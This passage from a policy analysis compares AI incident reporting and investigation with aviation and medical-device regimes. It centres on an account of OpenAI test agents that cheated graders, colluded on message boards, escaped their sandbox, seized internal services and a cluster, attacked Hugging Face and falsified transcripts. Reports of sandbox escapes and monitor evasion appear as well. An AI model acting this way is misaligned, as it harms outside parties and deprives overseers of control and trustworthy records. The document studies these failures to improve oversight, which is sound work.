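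Arnold and Llerena reply that a wide trigger is reasonable when each report is short. Developers could group less urgent events into periodic reports, and legislators could save the demanding requirements for the worst cases. If a report were required whenever agents gained network access or administrator control without the developer's permission, OpenAI would have had about five reportable episodes between late May and 19 July, according to its timeline: the internet access in May, the takeover of the shared service in June, the return to the internet on 8 July, the attack on Hugging Face and the takeover of the research cluster.

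Even a small office could read five reports in eight weeks. But if OpenAI had to report each agent separately, the attack on Hugging Face alone would have produced about 700. A workable rule would need to treat agents that share a model, a test and a means of communication as part of one incident, and specify what a report must contain. Arnold and Llerena list details that OpenAI's first announcement left out, including how strong the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. They would also give authorities investigative powers, because officials often won't know which details they need until after a serious event.

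## Who investigates a frontier model: the METR and Redwood inquiry against the NTSB standard

Even after a prompt report to an authority, somebody would still have had to investigate why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI investigated itself, with outside advisers and under the oversight of its own Safety and Security Committee, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). It also invited in three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, who published their findings on 26 August. The researchers worked fast and knew the technology well, but they could examine only what OpenAI agreed to. No airline or carmaker can impose that limit on the NTSB.

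### Six days at OpenAI

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July, and two METR staff and a Redwood researcher started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. They planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, which made six days in all.

The researchers were to establish which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. At OpenAI's request, the researchers also asked whether the design of ExploitGym, the hacking test, had contributed.

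OpenAI set the period that the inquiry covered, from 26 June, when an agent first gained administrator access to the shared internal service, to 13 July, when the attack on Hugging Face stopped. Nearly all the records the researchers read were from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' later takeover of an OpenAI research cluster. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation and what it planned to change.

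METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. The researchers could ask for data but not retrieve it themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, the records of what individual agents did and wrote, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On 3 August METR asked for broader data, but offered to proceed without it if the published report described the gap. OpenAI chose to proceed without it, which was faster. The researchers then took 15 messages about the attack from the agents' message board, looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them, and found three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

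OpenAI then assembled a fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. With these, the researchers traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced each one. They estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

The agreement let METR describe the inquiry's scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. According to METR, the published report notes every redaction that was important to the conclusions. OpenAI also allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100.

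METR also disclosed that it knew its report could discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It stands by its conclusions, but an investigator that needs the company's goodwill for its next case has a reason to be lenient in this one, even if nobody asks it to.

### Compared with an NTSB investigation

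| | METR and Redwood inquiry | NTSB investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to investigate | OpenAI invited the researchers | The NTSB decides, or the law requires it |
| Power to compel evidence | None | Subpoenas that a federal court will enforce |
| Scope | Seven questions and a range of dates, agreed with OpenAI | The NTSB sets it |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The NTSB publishes its report and a docket of evidence |
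| Access to what failed | Transcripts, but not the main model | The NTSB can take possession of wreckage and controls the tests |
| The organisation | Excluded | The NTSB examines management, staffing and regulators |
| Recommendations | OpenAI's planned remedies were out of scope | The NTSB addresses them to named organisations and asks for a reply |

The researchers had no power to compel evidence, but this did limited damage because OpenAI kept agreeing to provide more. If it had refused after the first visit, they would have had to publish an account based on a minority of the relevant records. METR praises OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming, and there is no reason to doubt it. But a developer with more to hide could provide less evidence or never invite outside investigators.

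OpenAI's control of the dates had a greater effect. The period it chose covers the attack and the two weeks before it, which makes sense for an account of the attack but less sense for finding causes, because the agents had learned to use improvised message boards during training in May. In the Tempe investigation, the NTSB went back five months, to Uber's decision to halve the crew of each car.

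The researchers also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a dangerous model is sensible and preserves the most important piece of evidence, but it meant that nobody outside the company could repeat the test with one condition changed, for example to see whether the agents would still break out if they were given only tasks they could solve. A public investigator could order such an experiment under secure conditions, much as the NTSB controls who tests a damaged engine.

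The largest omission is OpenAI as an organisation. An NTSB investigator would want to know who let the test continue after the alert on 27 June, what they knew about the agents' behaviour in May and whether anyone had the authority to stop the test. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's technical report also leaves out the exact instructions the agents received. METR describes them only in general terms, as telling each agent to use one specified vulnerability and warning that it would fail if it used another method.

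The NTSB is an imperfect standard. In its Tempe investigation, the agency too depended on data from the company whose product had failed. It also took about 20 months to publish its report, whereas METR and Redwood took 28 days from their agreement with OpenAI. A developer may replace a model several times in 20 months, so an AI investigator would need to publish early findings, as the NTSB did after the collision near Reagan National Airport.

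### Transcripts as a flight recorder

In an inquiry like this, transcripts serve as the flight recorder. They contain the commands an agent ran, the results it received and the reasoning it wrote. With the message board, they let the researchers trace an idea from the agent that first proposed it to the hundreds that acted on it.

OpenAI's transcripts are less precise than a flight recorder. The NTSB could time the decisions of Uber's software to a fraction of a second, but the transcripts did not record when individual actions happened. The researchers had to estimate the times, mostly from moments when an agent saw a clock. Most of the transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity.

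On its third visit, the inquiry also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI stated in its own report, published the same day, that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs. If they conflict, no outside body is responsible for deciding which is right.

Other companies' records can help in such cases, as Volvo's did in Tempe. Hugging Face kept its own records of the break-in. For some technical details, METR relied on the timelines that Hugging Face and OpenAI had published. But Hugging Face could record only what the agents did on its servers, not what they had done inside OpenAI or why.

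For that, investigators rely heavily on the model's written reasoning, which can leave things out, as a pilot's commentary on a flight might. An aircraft's recorder measures speed and altitude whatever the pilots are thinking. In July the agents' reasoning seems to have been fairly frank. They wrote openly about cheating, and the researchers searched for attempts to doctor the reasoning itself and found none.

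Future investigators may have less of a model's reasoning to read. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

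The researchers also had far too much evidence to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and the message board held more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. METR found that these agents were often unreliable. One described an attacking agent's disguised change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious.

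GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no case in which the model lied about the evidence, but could not rule this out. It is as if the NTSB had to use an aircraft's autopilot to read the flight recorder. A public investigator would have as many records to read, so it would need a large computing budget, models from more than one developer and enough people to check the models' work.

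Evidence also has to survive until investigators arrive. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service in early July, it cleared the agents' earlier message board, though it says it preserved the old service's storage. Its staff did not know that an attack on another company would follow. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's reporting rules clearly required them to preserve evidence the way an aircraft operator must.

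### What the inquiry could say about causes

The inquiry explained the attack itself in detail. The unreleased research model ran about 95% of the agents. Many of them had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be hacked with the specified vulnerability. Such a task gives an agent a reason to look for another way to pass.

The researchers also found that the agents wanted to learn how to fool the automated scorer, not just steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to reject any answer they had obtained improperly. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, though the researchers did not have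 time to check these classifications closely. In fact, OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its answer, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

The agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

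These figures are weaker evidence of a widespread tendency than they seem. The agents were mostly copies of one model, working on similar tasks and reading each other's messages, so they did not make 533 independent decisions. A single persuasive message could have influenced hundreds of them. Someone would have to test copies separately to find out how readily the model would attack another company without such encouragement.

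The inquiry could not do this. Shortly before going to OpenAI, METR had published a plan for investigating incidents of this kind. Under that plan, METR would have examined whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and how to address it. The agreement with OpenAI covered none of these questions. They matter most for a model-level hazard, and the answers might also apply to later models trained in the same way.

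Agents on the message board readily took orders from each other. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behavior. The investigators recorded the suggestion but could not pursue it, because causes in training were outside the inquiry's scope.

OpenAI did examine the training. It lists four kinds of behaviour that contributed to the attack: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It found cases in which training had rewarded such behaviour. For instance, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future.

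OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this grew out of exercises that taught agents to work together using an approved tool. That explanation is plausible and fits the researcher's suggestion, but a rise in one run does not establish that the exercises caused it. A stronger test would compare the model with one trained in the same way but without the exercises.

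OpenAI also identified failures outside the model. It already had systems that monitor the written reasoning of many of its agents, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these systems would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved that version using what it learned from the attack, so the estimate is a poor guide to how well the systems would catch something unfamiliar.

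OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. The public therefore has a fairly independent account of what the agents did, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of how training had shaped them.

### A public investigator

Arnold and Llerena, the LawAI researchers who had analysed OpenAI's reporting duties, proposed a stronger alternative in The Guardian. They want Congress to create a federal body, modelled on the NTSB, to investigate serious AI incidents. It could compel documents and testimony, employ people able to examine the systems involved, and bring in outside experts such as METR. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their article at length.

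If Congress followed the NTSB model closely, the developer could correct factual errors but could not block the findings. The law would protect some confidential information, but the investigator, not the developer, would decide how to apply that protection.

Developers would probably object mainly that such a body would hold secrets of great value to rivals and hackers, including details of how models are trained. Arnold and Llerena would limit this risk by opening investigations only after clearly defined events, confining each one to the incident and giving a single agency priority so that several do not collect the same evidence. These limits are reasonable, but an investigation confined too tightly to the incident would miss its origins in training, as the METR and Redwood inquiry did. The scope of each investigation would have to include the incident's causes, however early they arose.

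The government might also struggle to hire people who can do this work. The proposal partly addresses this by allowing partnerships with outside experts. METR's researchers would be in a stronger position working with an agency that had subpoena power, because they would no longer depend on the developer to decide what they saw.

Which events trigger an investigation would matter as much as the investigating body's powers, since a body that acted only after deaths would not have investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The body would also have to learn of an event in time, and the victim of the next attack might not notice it.

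A coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked for something quicker in a letter to the Trump administration, which MacKenzie summarises in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI led the letter, and other signatories came from FAR.AI, Palisade Research, the Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen. They asked for an independent investigation, with help from independent auditors, into how the breach occurred, whether existing safeguards and reporting mechanisms were adequate, and how to prevent another breach.

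This covers much of what OpenAI's agreement with METR left out, including the safeguards. The administration could also begin without waiting for Congress to create an agency. But MacKenzie's summary includes no new powers for the inquiry and nothing about who would control publication. Investigators would have to rely on the authority the agency in charge already had.

If the White House starts an inquiry, it can also narrow it, delay it or keep it secret. Congress made the NTSB independent of the Department of Transportation partly to avoid this problem. The coalition could reply that independent auditors would make interference harder and that an imperfect inquiry now is better than an ideal one years later. That argument is persuasive for a single incident, especially while records and memories are fresh, but less so for a permanent arrangement, because each new incident would require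 another request.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, an outside evaluator, "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

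Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a month earlier that the evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. This could fill the biggest gap in the July inquiry. The METR and Redwood researchers arrived at OpenAI more than two months after the message boards appeared, whereas an evaluator already inside the company can investigate the cause as soon as a model begins to behave strangely in training.

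Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains, but it can require redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

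METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and tell readers whether the findings depended on the missing material. This is much better than undisclosed redaction, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because they cannot check the evidence as they can in an NTSB docket. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would be especially useful.

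SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected to the plan before it began, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that Anthropic could withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks these ties would disqualify many METR staff under the standards for financial auditors.

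Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. That addresses the concern about money but not the one about friendships. A stronger reply is that few people outside the developers have the necessary skills, so strict rules on social ties might leave no qualified evaluators. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. Repeatable tests would also help with independence, because an evaluator with no ties to the company could rerun them.

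Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. The embarrassment of breaking a public commitment is a real deterrent for Anthropic, but it is weakest when the evaluators are about to publish something more embarrassing.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays.

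The agreed scopes are open to the same criticism as the July inquiry, since OpenAI could again leave out the questions it least wants outsiders to ask. OpenAI could reply that four organisations using different methods will together see more than one would, and that each can decline terms it finds too narrow. That reply would be stronger if every assessor had to publish what it had asked to examine and what OpenAI had refused.

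Because METR now works inside both companies, it may be the first outsider to see the same dangerous tendency in models from two developers. But either developer's right to redact could prevent METR from warning the other.

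## What these systems can and cannot detect in a frontier model

The five questions that United's near miss at Dulles raised have different answers in aviation, in medicine and under each of the AI laws:

| System | What triggers a report | Who must report | Who investigates | Where they look for a cause | Who gets the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB (aviation) | Death, serious injury, substantial damage, or a listed event, including some near misses | Aircraft operator | NTSB, with subpoenas | Crew, company, design and regulator | The public and the organisations named in recommendations |
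| FDA (medical devices) | Death, serious injury, or (for companies) a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Mostly the manufacturer | The device and how people used it | FDA, the public through a database, and users if there is a recall |
| EU, high-risk systems | One of four harms | Provider of the system | Provider; an authority can follow up | The system | National authority or AI Office |
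| EU, general-purpose models | One of the same four harms; under the Code, also a serious cybersecurity breach | Provider of the model | Provider; the AI Office can evaluate the model | Under the Code, the model's inputs, outputs and safeguards | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| California | Death or injury from unauthorised access to weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Frontier developer | Nobody has to | The law requires no cause | OES, in confidence |

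Only the EU's rules on general-purpose models and California's law apply to a model rather than a product, and neither requires anyone outside the company to find out why an event happened. Legislators could change that, but it would help only if the methods used to investigate aviation accidents and monitor medical devices suit a trained model, and there are serious arguments that they do not.

### Waiting for harm

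Aviation and medicine learned much of what they know from fatal accidents, and their reporting duties reflect this. Wei and Heim found that mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. A similar rule for AI could leave a dangerous model running in thousands of products until one of them hurt somebody. The European Commission (2025) mentioned AI hazards in its draft guidance, but the EU AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents.

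This is a good objection to the AI laws as written but a weaker one to the older systems, because the FDA and the NTSB both require reports of some events that hurt nobody. Wei and Heim's own scheme starts even earlier. Its four stages are a hazard in the system, a situation that exposes the hazard to the outside world, a near miss and a harm event.

In the bookkeeping example, the model's tendency to cheat is the hazard, and connecting the model to a company's accounts creates the situation. If an accountant catches a faked reconciliation in time, that is a near miss. If nobody does and the company loses money, it is a harm event. Some reporting systems in nuclear power and aviation appear to accept reports of hazards as well as incidents. Wei and Heim think AI may need a separate channel for hazards, because sometimes only outside experts, or red-teamers who attack a system to find its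 weaknesses, can discover them.

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, proposed a compromise in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, but reporting near misses would be voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that sweeping disclosure rules can backfire by producing information of little use. He preferred to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

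NASA runs a voluntary, confidential near-miss reporting programme for American railways, inspired by the one for aviation, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, so a voluntary scheme might receive reports mainly from the most careful of them. Requiring developers to report a short list of serious near misses, as aviation does, would avoid this problem and meet much of Thierer's objection.

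*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries on how they govern AI, including whether their reporting explicitly covers near misses or precursors of major risks. SB 53 explicitly covers these only in its rule on deception, and the AI Act does not explicitly cover them.

### One event or a rate?

Unlike a crash, a model's tendency to cheat has no single date or place, because it appears in some runs and not in others, across many products at once. If developers had to file a report for each event, a regulator might receive thousands of reports about a single hazard, or none.

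Medicine has long dealt with harms that no single case can establish. The FDA used health records to find out how often children on beta-blockers developed low blood sugar. Bommasani and colleagues also mention the American system in which two federal agencies jointly collect reports of medical problems after vaccination.

In September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on unnamed sources, described investigations by OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers into tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Models had bypassed guardrails, escaped sandboxes, hijacked websites and tried to avoid monitoring. Some episodes happened in the real world and others in internal tests, including tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. The total included failed attempts, and most episodes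 were not known to have caused real-world harm.

That total is hard to interpret without the number of runs behind it or a breakdown by severity. Companies test their models hundreds of thousands of times or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour can produce a large count.

Mills does give one rate, from the system card (a safety document that a developer publishes with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in adversarial tests. Suppose a developer carries out 200,000 runs of such a test. At 1.5%, it will record 3,000 attempted escapes:

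200,000 × 0.015 = 3,000

If the law required a separate report on each of 3,000 attempts, a regulator would receive about eight a day for a year, nearly all describing the same behaviour in the same model. A single entry recording 3,000 attempts in 200,000 runs, with the model's version, instructions and tools, would be more useful and much quicker to read.

The count could also be misleading without the number of runs. If the developer tested its next version 400,000 times and recorded 4,000 attempts, the number of reports would rise by a third while the rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. The OECD's count of AI incidents has this weakness. It rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, but that could be because AI became more dangerous, more people used it or journalists paid more attention.

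Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that people trust aviation far more because the government knows how safe flying is "on a per mile basis". A regulator of AI agents would need a different unit, such as completed tasks of a particular kind.

Rates are much less helpful for rare events. Suppose an agent attacks an outside company once in every million runs. A test of 200,000 runs would have about an 82% chance of containing no attacks. A test of that size with no attacks would rule out only rates above about one in 67,000, with 95% confidence. A product that handled ten million tasks a day under the same conditions could therefore have up to 150 attacks a day without contradicting the test.

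Case-by-case reports suit rare attacks, because investigators need to examine each one closely, as the NTSB does with a crash. For a tendency that appears in one or two of every hundred runs, such reports would mostly repeat each other, and a rate would be more informative.

The 1.5% comes from adversarial tests, so it does not measure how often Claude Opus 5.5 tries to escape when customers use it. Anthropic emphasised that the model could not complete the tasks in these tests without escaping. Most customers' tasks presumably have a legitimate solution.

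Suppose one customer task in 1,000 cannot be completed as given, perhaps because a file is missing, and the model responds to those tasks as it did in the test, where it made 15 escape attempts per 1,000 tasks. It would then make 15 attempts per million customer tasks. But customers also give the model different instructions and tools, so the true rate could be well above or below that. Developers would have to monitor real use to find out.

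### Counting one failure in many products

A rate also depends on what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues leave open how to count harm from one model across many deployments, when an incident begins and ends, and whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many.

There may be no single right way to count incidents, because different decisions require different counts. Suppose one model fakes 5,000 reconciliations in 40 bookkeeping products. An official estimating the harm to customers needs to know about all 5,000. An official warning the companies that sell the products needs a list of the 40 products. The developer deciding whether to retrain the model can count them all as one hazard.

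A register of incidents could provide all three counts if every report identified the model and version. Similarly, aviation investigators examine each crash separately, but the FAA can issue one directive for every aircraft that shares a design, as it did for the 737 MAX.

Current reporting forms would make it difficult to identify the general-purpose model inside a product. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template identifies a product by its number in an EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software and firmware versions, none of which necessarily shows which model it uses.

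Analysts would also need to know whether the runs were independent of each other, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not independent.

### Causes that lie in training

Investigators might collect every record of an incident and still fail to find its cause. Engineers could read the conditions that activated MCAS, but nobody can yet read a model's weights in the same way. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy was not obvious even to OpenAI.

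Investigators can run a model again under the same conditions, which they cannot do with a crashed aircraft. Suppose an agent deleted entries from an activity log while working on an impossible task. Investigators could restore the same version of the model, with the same instructions, tools and memory, and repeat the task 1,000 times, then do the same with a solvable version of the task. If the agent deleted entries in 40 runs of the impossible task but only two of the solvable one, they would have good evidence, without having to interpret the model's weights, that impossible tasks make the agent more likely to delete entries.

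Investigators could also test copies of the model that the developer saved at different stages of training. If the behaviour first appeared after a particular set of exercises, those exercises would be a likely cause, and the developer could check by training a model without them.

These experiments require good records. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training data, learning method and standing instructions. They also include the software around the model. For example, a coding agent might fail to fix a bug because that software showed it only some of the error messages. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and malicious text on a web page. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, such as misunderstanding a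 user's request.

To tell these causes apart, investigators need logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. Ezell and colleagues distinguish what a company should report from what it should keep and show investigators on request. This would keep the first report short without losing the evidence. SB 53 requires only four items and does not require a developer to keep incident logs.

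Incidents involving AI agents are harder to reconstruct than those involving simpler systems. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on an attack against an agent should contain. The list includes what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, the tools it used and its messages to other agents. An agent may combine tools and outside data for the first time during the incident, so nobody could have tested the combination beforehand. If several agents run in parallel on machines whose clocks disagree, even the order of events may be uncertain.

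The AI Act requires companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, though legislators have postponed this duty. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that six months may be too short if an attacker gradually plants false information in an agent's memory. The Act also does not specify that logs must record tool calls or changes to memory.

A rerun can also change the condition that investigators most want to study. After Anthropic's models attacked outside companies during tests, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. Investigators cannot responsibly let it attack real companies again, so they would have to build a replica, where Claude would be right to conclude that the internet was not real. They could still plant evidence that the internet was real and see how Claude responded, but this would not exactly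 repeat the incident.

Reruns can show when and how often a behaviour appears, and sometimes which part of training may have caused it, even if nobody can explain how the weights produce it. Doctors have withdrawn harmful drugs on weaker evidence. But outsiders need the developer's cooperation, or legal powers, to run these experiments.

Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that companies can provide wider access than OpenAI did in July. It let METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend it.

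### Whether a correction holds

Software companies can often patch a security flaw, but Wei and Heim warn that developers may not be able to fix a safety problem in a model as easily. Further training may stop the unsafe behaviour only in the cases it covers.

Some corrections could make the hazard harder to detect. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. A developer that used such training after an incident might see fewer warning signs in the model's written reasoning while the model continued to cheat.

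Corrections also fail in other industries, as the FAA's first remedy for the MAX did. A regulator could ask how often a model showed a behaviour before and after the correction, both in the original test and in new tests not used in training. Suppose attempted escapes fell from 1.5% to 0.1% in the original test but only to 1.2% in a new one. The developer would have taught the model to behave well in a familiar setting without removing much of the hazard.

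Some corrections seem to last, since cheating that users reported in earlier Claude models no longer appeared in recent ones. But Anthropic says it had described milder forms of its models' later misconduct in earlier system cards. In those cases, the company knew about the tendency and published it but did not prevent more serious versions.

### When the first accident could be the worst

Aviation improved through a long series of crashes, each of which left most of the world's aircraft and passengers unharmed. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that aviation accepts that some failures will happen and invests heavily in learning from each one. That approach makes little sense for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because the first failure could kill more people than the lessons from it would save.

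One reply is that smaller accidents usually precede large ones. Mills reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face attack the most severe incident the company had seen. In September, as further episodes emerged, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models without waiting for a catastrophe, and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had better safeguards.

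But that reply depends on the small events having the same causes as the large one. Frequent sandbox escapes may be a good warning of a more damaging escape. They are little evidence of whether a model can design a weapon, and there might be no earlier incident to report before someone first misuses that ability successfully. People may also fail to act on the warnings they do get, as happened with the near misses around Reagan National Airport.

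Nuclear regulators have dealt with this problem by refusing to license a reactor until its designers have analysed accidents that have never happened. Detecting the most severe risks from AI would have to depend mainly on testing for dangerous abilities before release. Incident reports could not replace those tests, but they could help correct them, for instance when an agent did something that evaluators had thought it could not do.

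### Separating reports from liability

Even a well-chosen trigger achieves little if people hide events. Companies and employees often cite fear of liability as a reason not to report, according to Wei and Heim. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court. Companies that expect a lawsuit may also keep fewer records.

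Ansari summarises a 2026 article by Michael Chatzipanagiotis, who argues that the EU could improve the AI Act's incident rules by borrowing two principles from aviation. The EU would separate reporting from liability and create independent authorities to investigate incidents. Ansari adds that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

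Under the AI Act, by contrast, the AI Office both receives developers' reports and supervises the developers, and the Commission can fine them. A developer that describes its mistakes candidly may be giving the Commission evidence for a fine.

Jeanmarie is more optimistic about litigation. She told Bloomberg Government that a company can use its participation in a reporting system to show in court that it acted reasonably. This would help a company that made improvements based on its reports, but if a company reported the same hazard three times and changed nothing, its reports would be evidence of its negligence.

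Complete immunity would be unfair to victims, such as a company whose servers an agent has damaged. The American rule for aviation offers a compromise. It keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of damages suits but lets people prove the facts in other ways. An equivalent rule for AI could protect a developer's report and its analysis of the cause, while a court could still order the developer to hand over the original logs.

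Compulsory reporting can also change how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite a study of American data-breach laws which found that mandatory reporting to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole for encrypted data.

Vague rules are easier to evade. When NHTSA's requirements were unclear about which safety-defect documents carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that any defects existed. One later recalled vehicles for the same problems the agency had identified. SB 53's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" leaves developers at least as much room for argument.

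Wei and Heim chose nine industries that already had well-established reporting systems, so their study cannot show how much safer reporting made those industries. They also did not weigh the costs of reporting for AI against its benefits. They doubt that aviation's voluntary programmes would transfer easily to AI. Some of those programmes depend on labour unions, which barely exist in AI, and on close cooperation between the regulator and the industry, which might give AI companies too much influence over their regulator.

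### Missing constraints and learned tendencies

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method of accident analysis that does not depend on what anybody intended. She treats safety as a problem of control, in which an accident happens when a system's controls fail to keep it within certain limits, which she calls safety constraints. The controller may be a pilot, a computer program, a company's management or a regulator. Each gives instructions, receives feedback and acts on a model of what is happening, which may be wrong.

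An analyst using Leveson's method starts with the hazard and the constraint that should have prevented it, then maps everyone and everything that helped enforce that constraint. For each, the analyst asks what it did or failed to do, what information it had and why its action seemed reasonable at the time. The analyst then looks for weaknesses in the whole system, such as warnings that never reached the people who needed them, and recommends new or stronger constraints.

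Fowler, de Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior (2025) used Leveson's method in *Air Accident Analysis with AI* when they explored whether AI could help investigators re-examine British Airways Flight 5390. In 1990 the aircraft's windscreen blew out because a maintenance manager had fitted it with bolts that were too small. The method leads investigators to ask why the airline's procedures did not require a second person to check the work, whereas an investigator looking for someone to blame could stop at the manager.

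The method explains a good deal about the cases involving software:

| Case | Constraint | Why the controls did not enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Uber crash in Tempe | The car must not hit someone crossing the road | The software delayed braking without alerting the operator, and Uber rarely checked whether operators were watching |
| Boeing 737 MAX | One false reading must not repeatedly push the nose down | MCAS relied on one sensor, and most pilots did not know it existed |
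| GPT-4o update | An update must not make the model endorse harmful plans | OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave user approval too much weight |
| Hugging Face attack | Agents under test must not reach other companies' servers | The sandbox had flaws, and staff who handled the July outage did not know what another team had seen in May |

Under this approach, investigators of the Hugging Face attack would look at OpenAI's management and monitoring, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine. They also would not have to settle whether the agents meant to deceive anyone.

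An analyst who looked only at the sandbox would recommend closing its flaws, and might miss the model's learned tendency to pursue a goal by unintended means. OpenAI closed the flaws in early July, and its agents were back on the internet within days.

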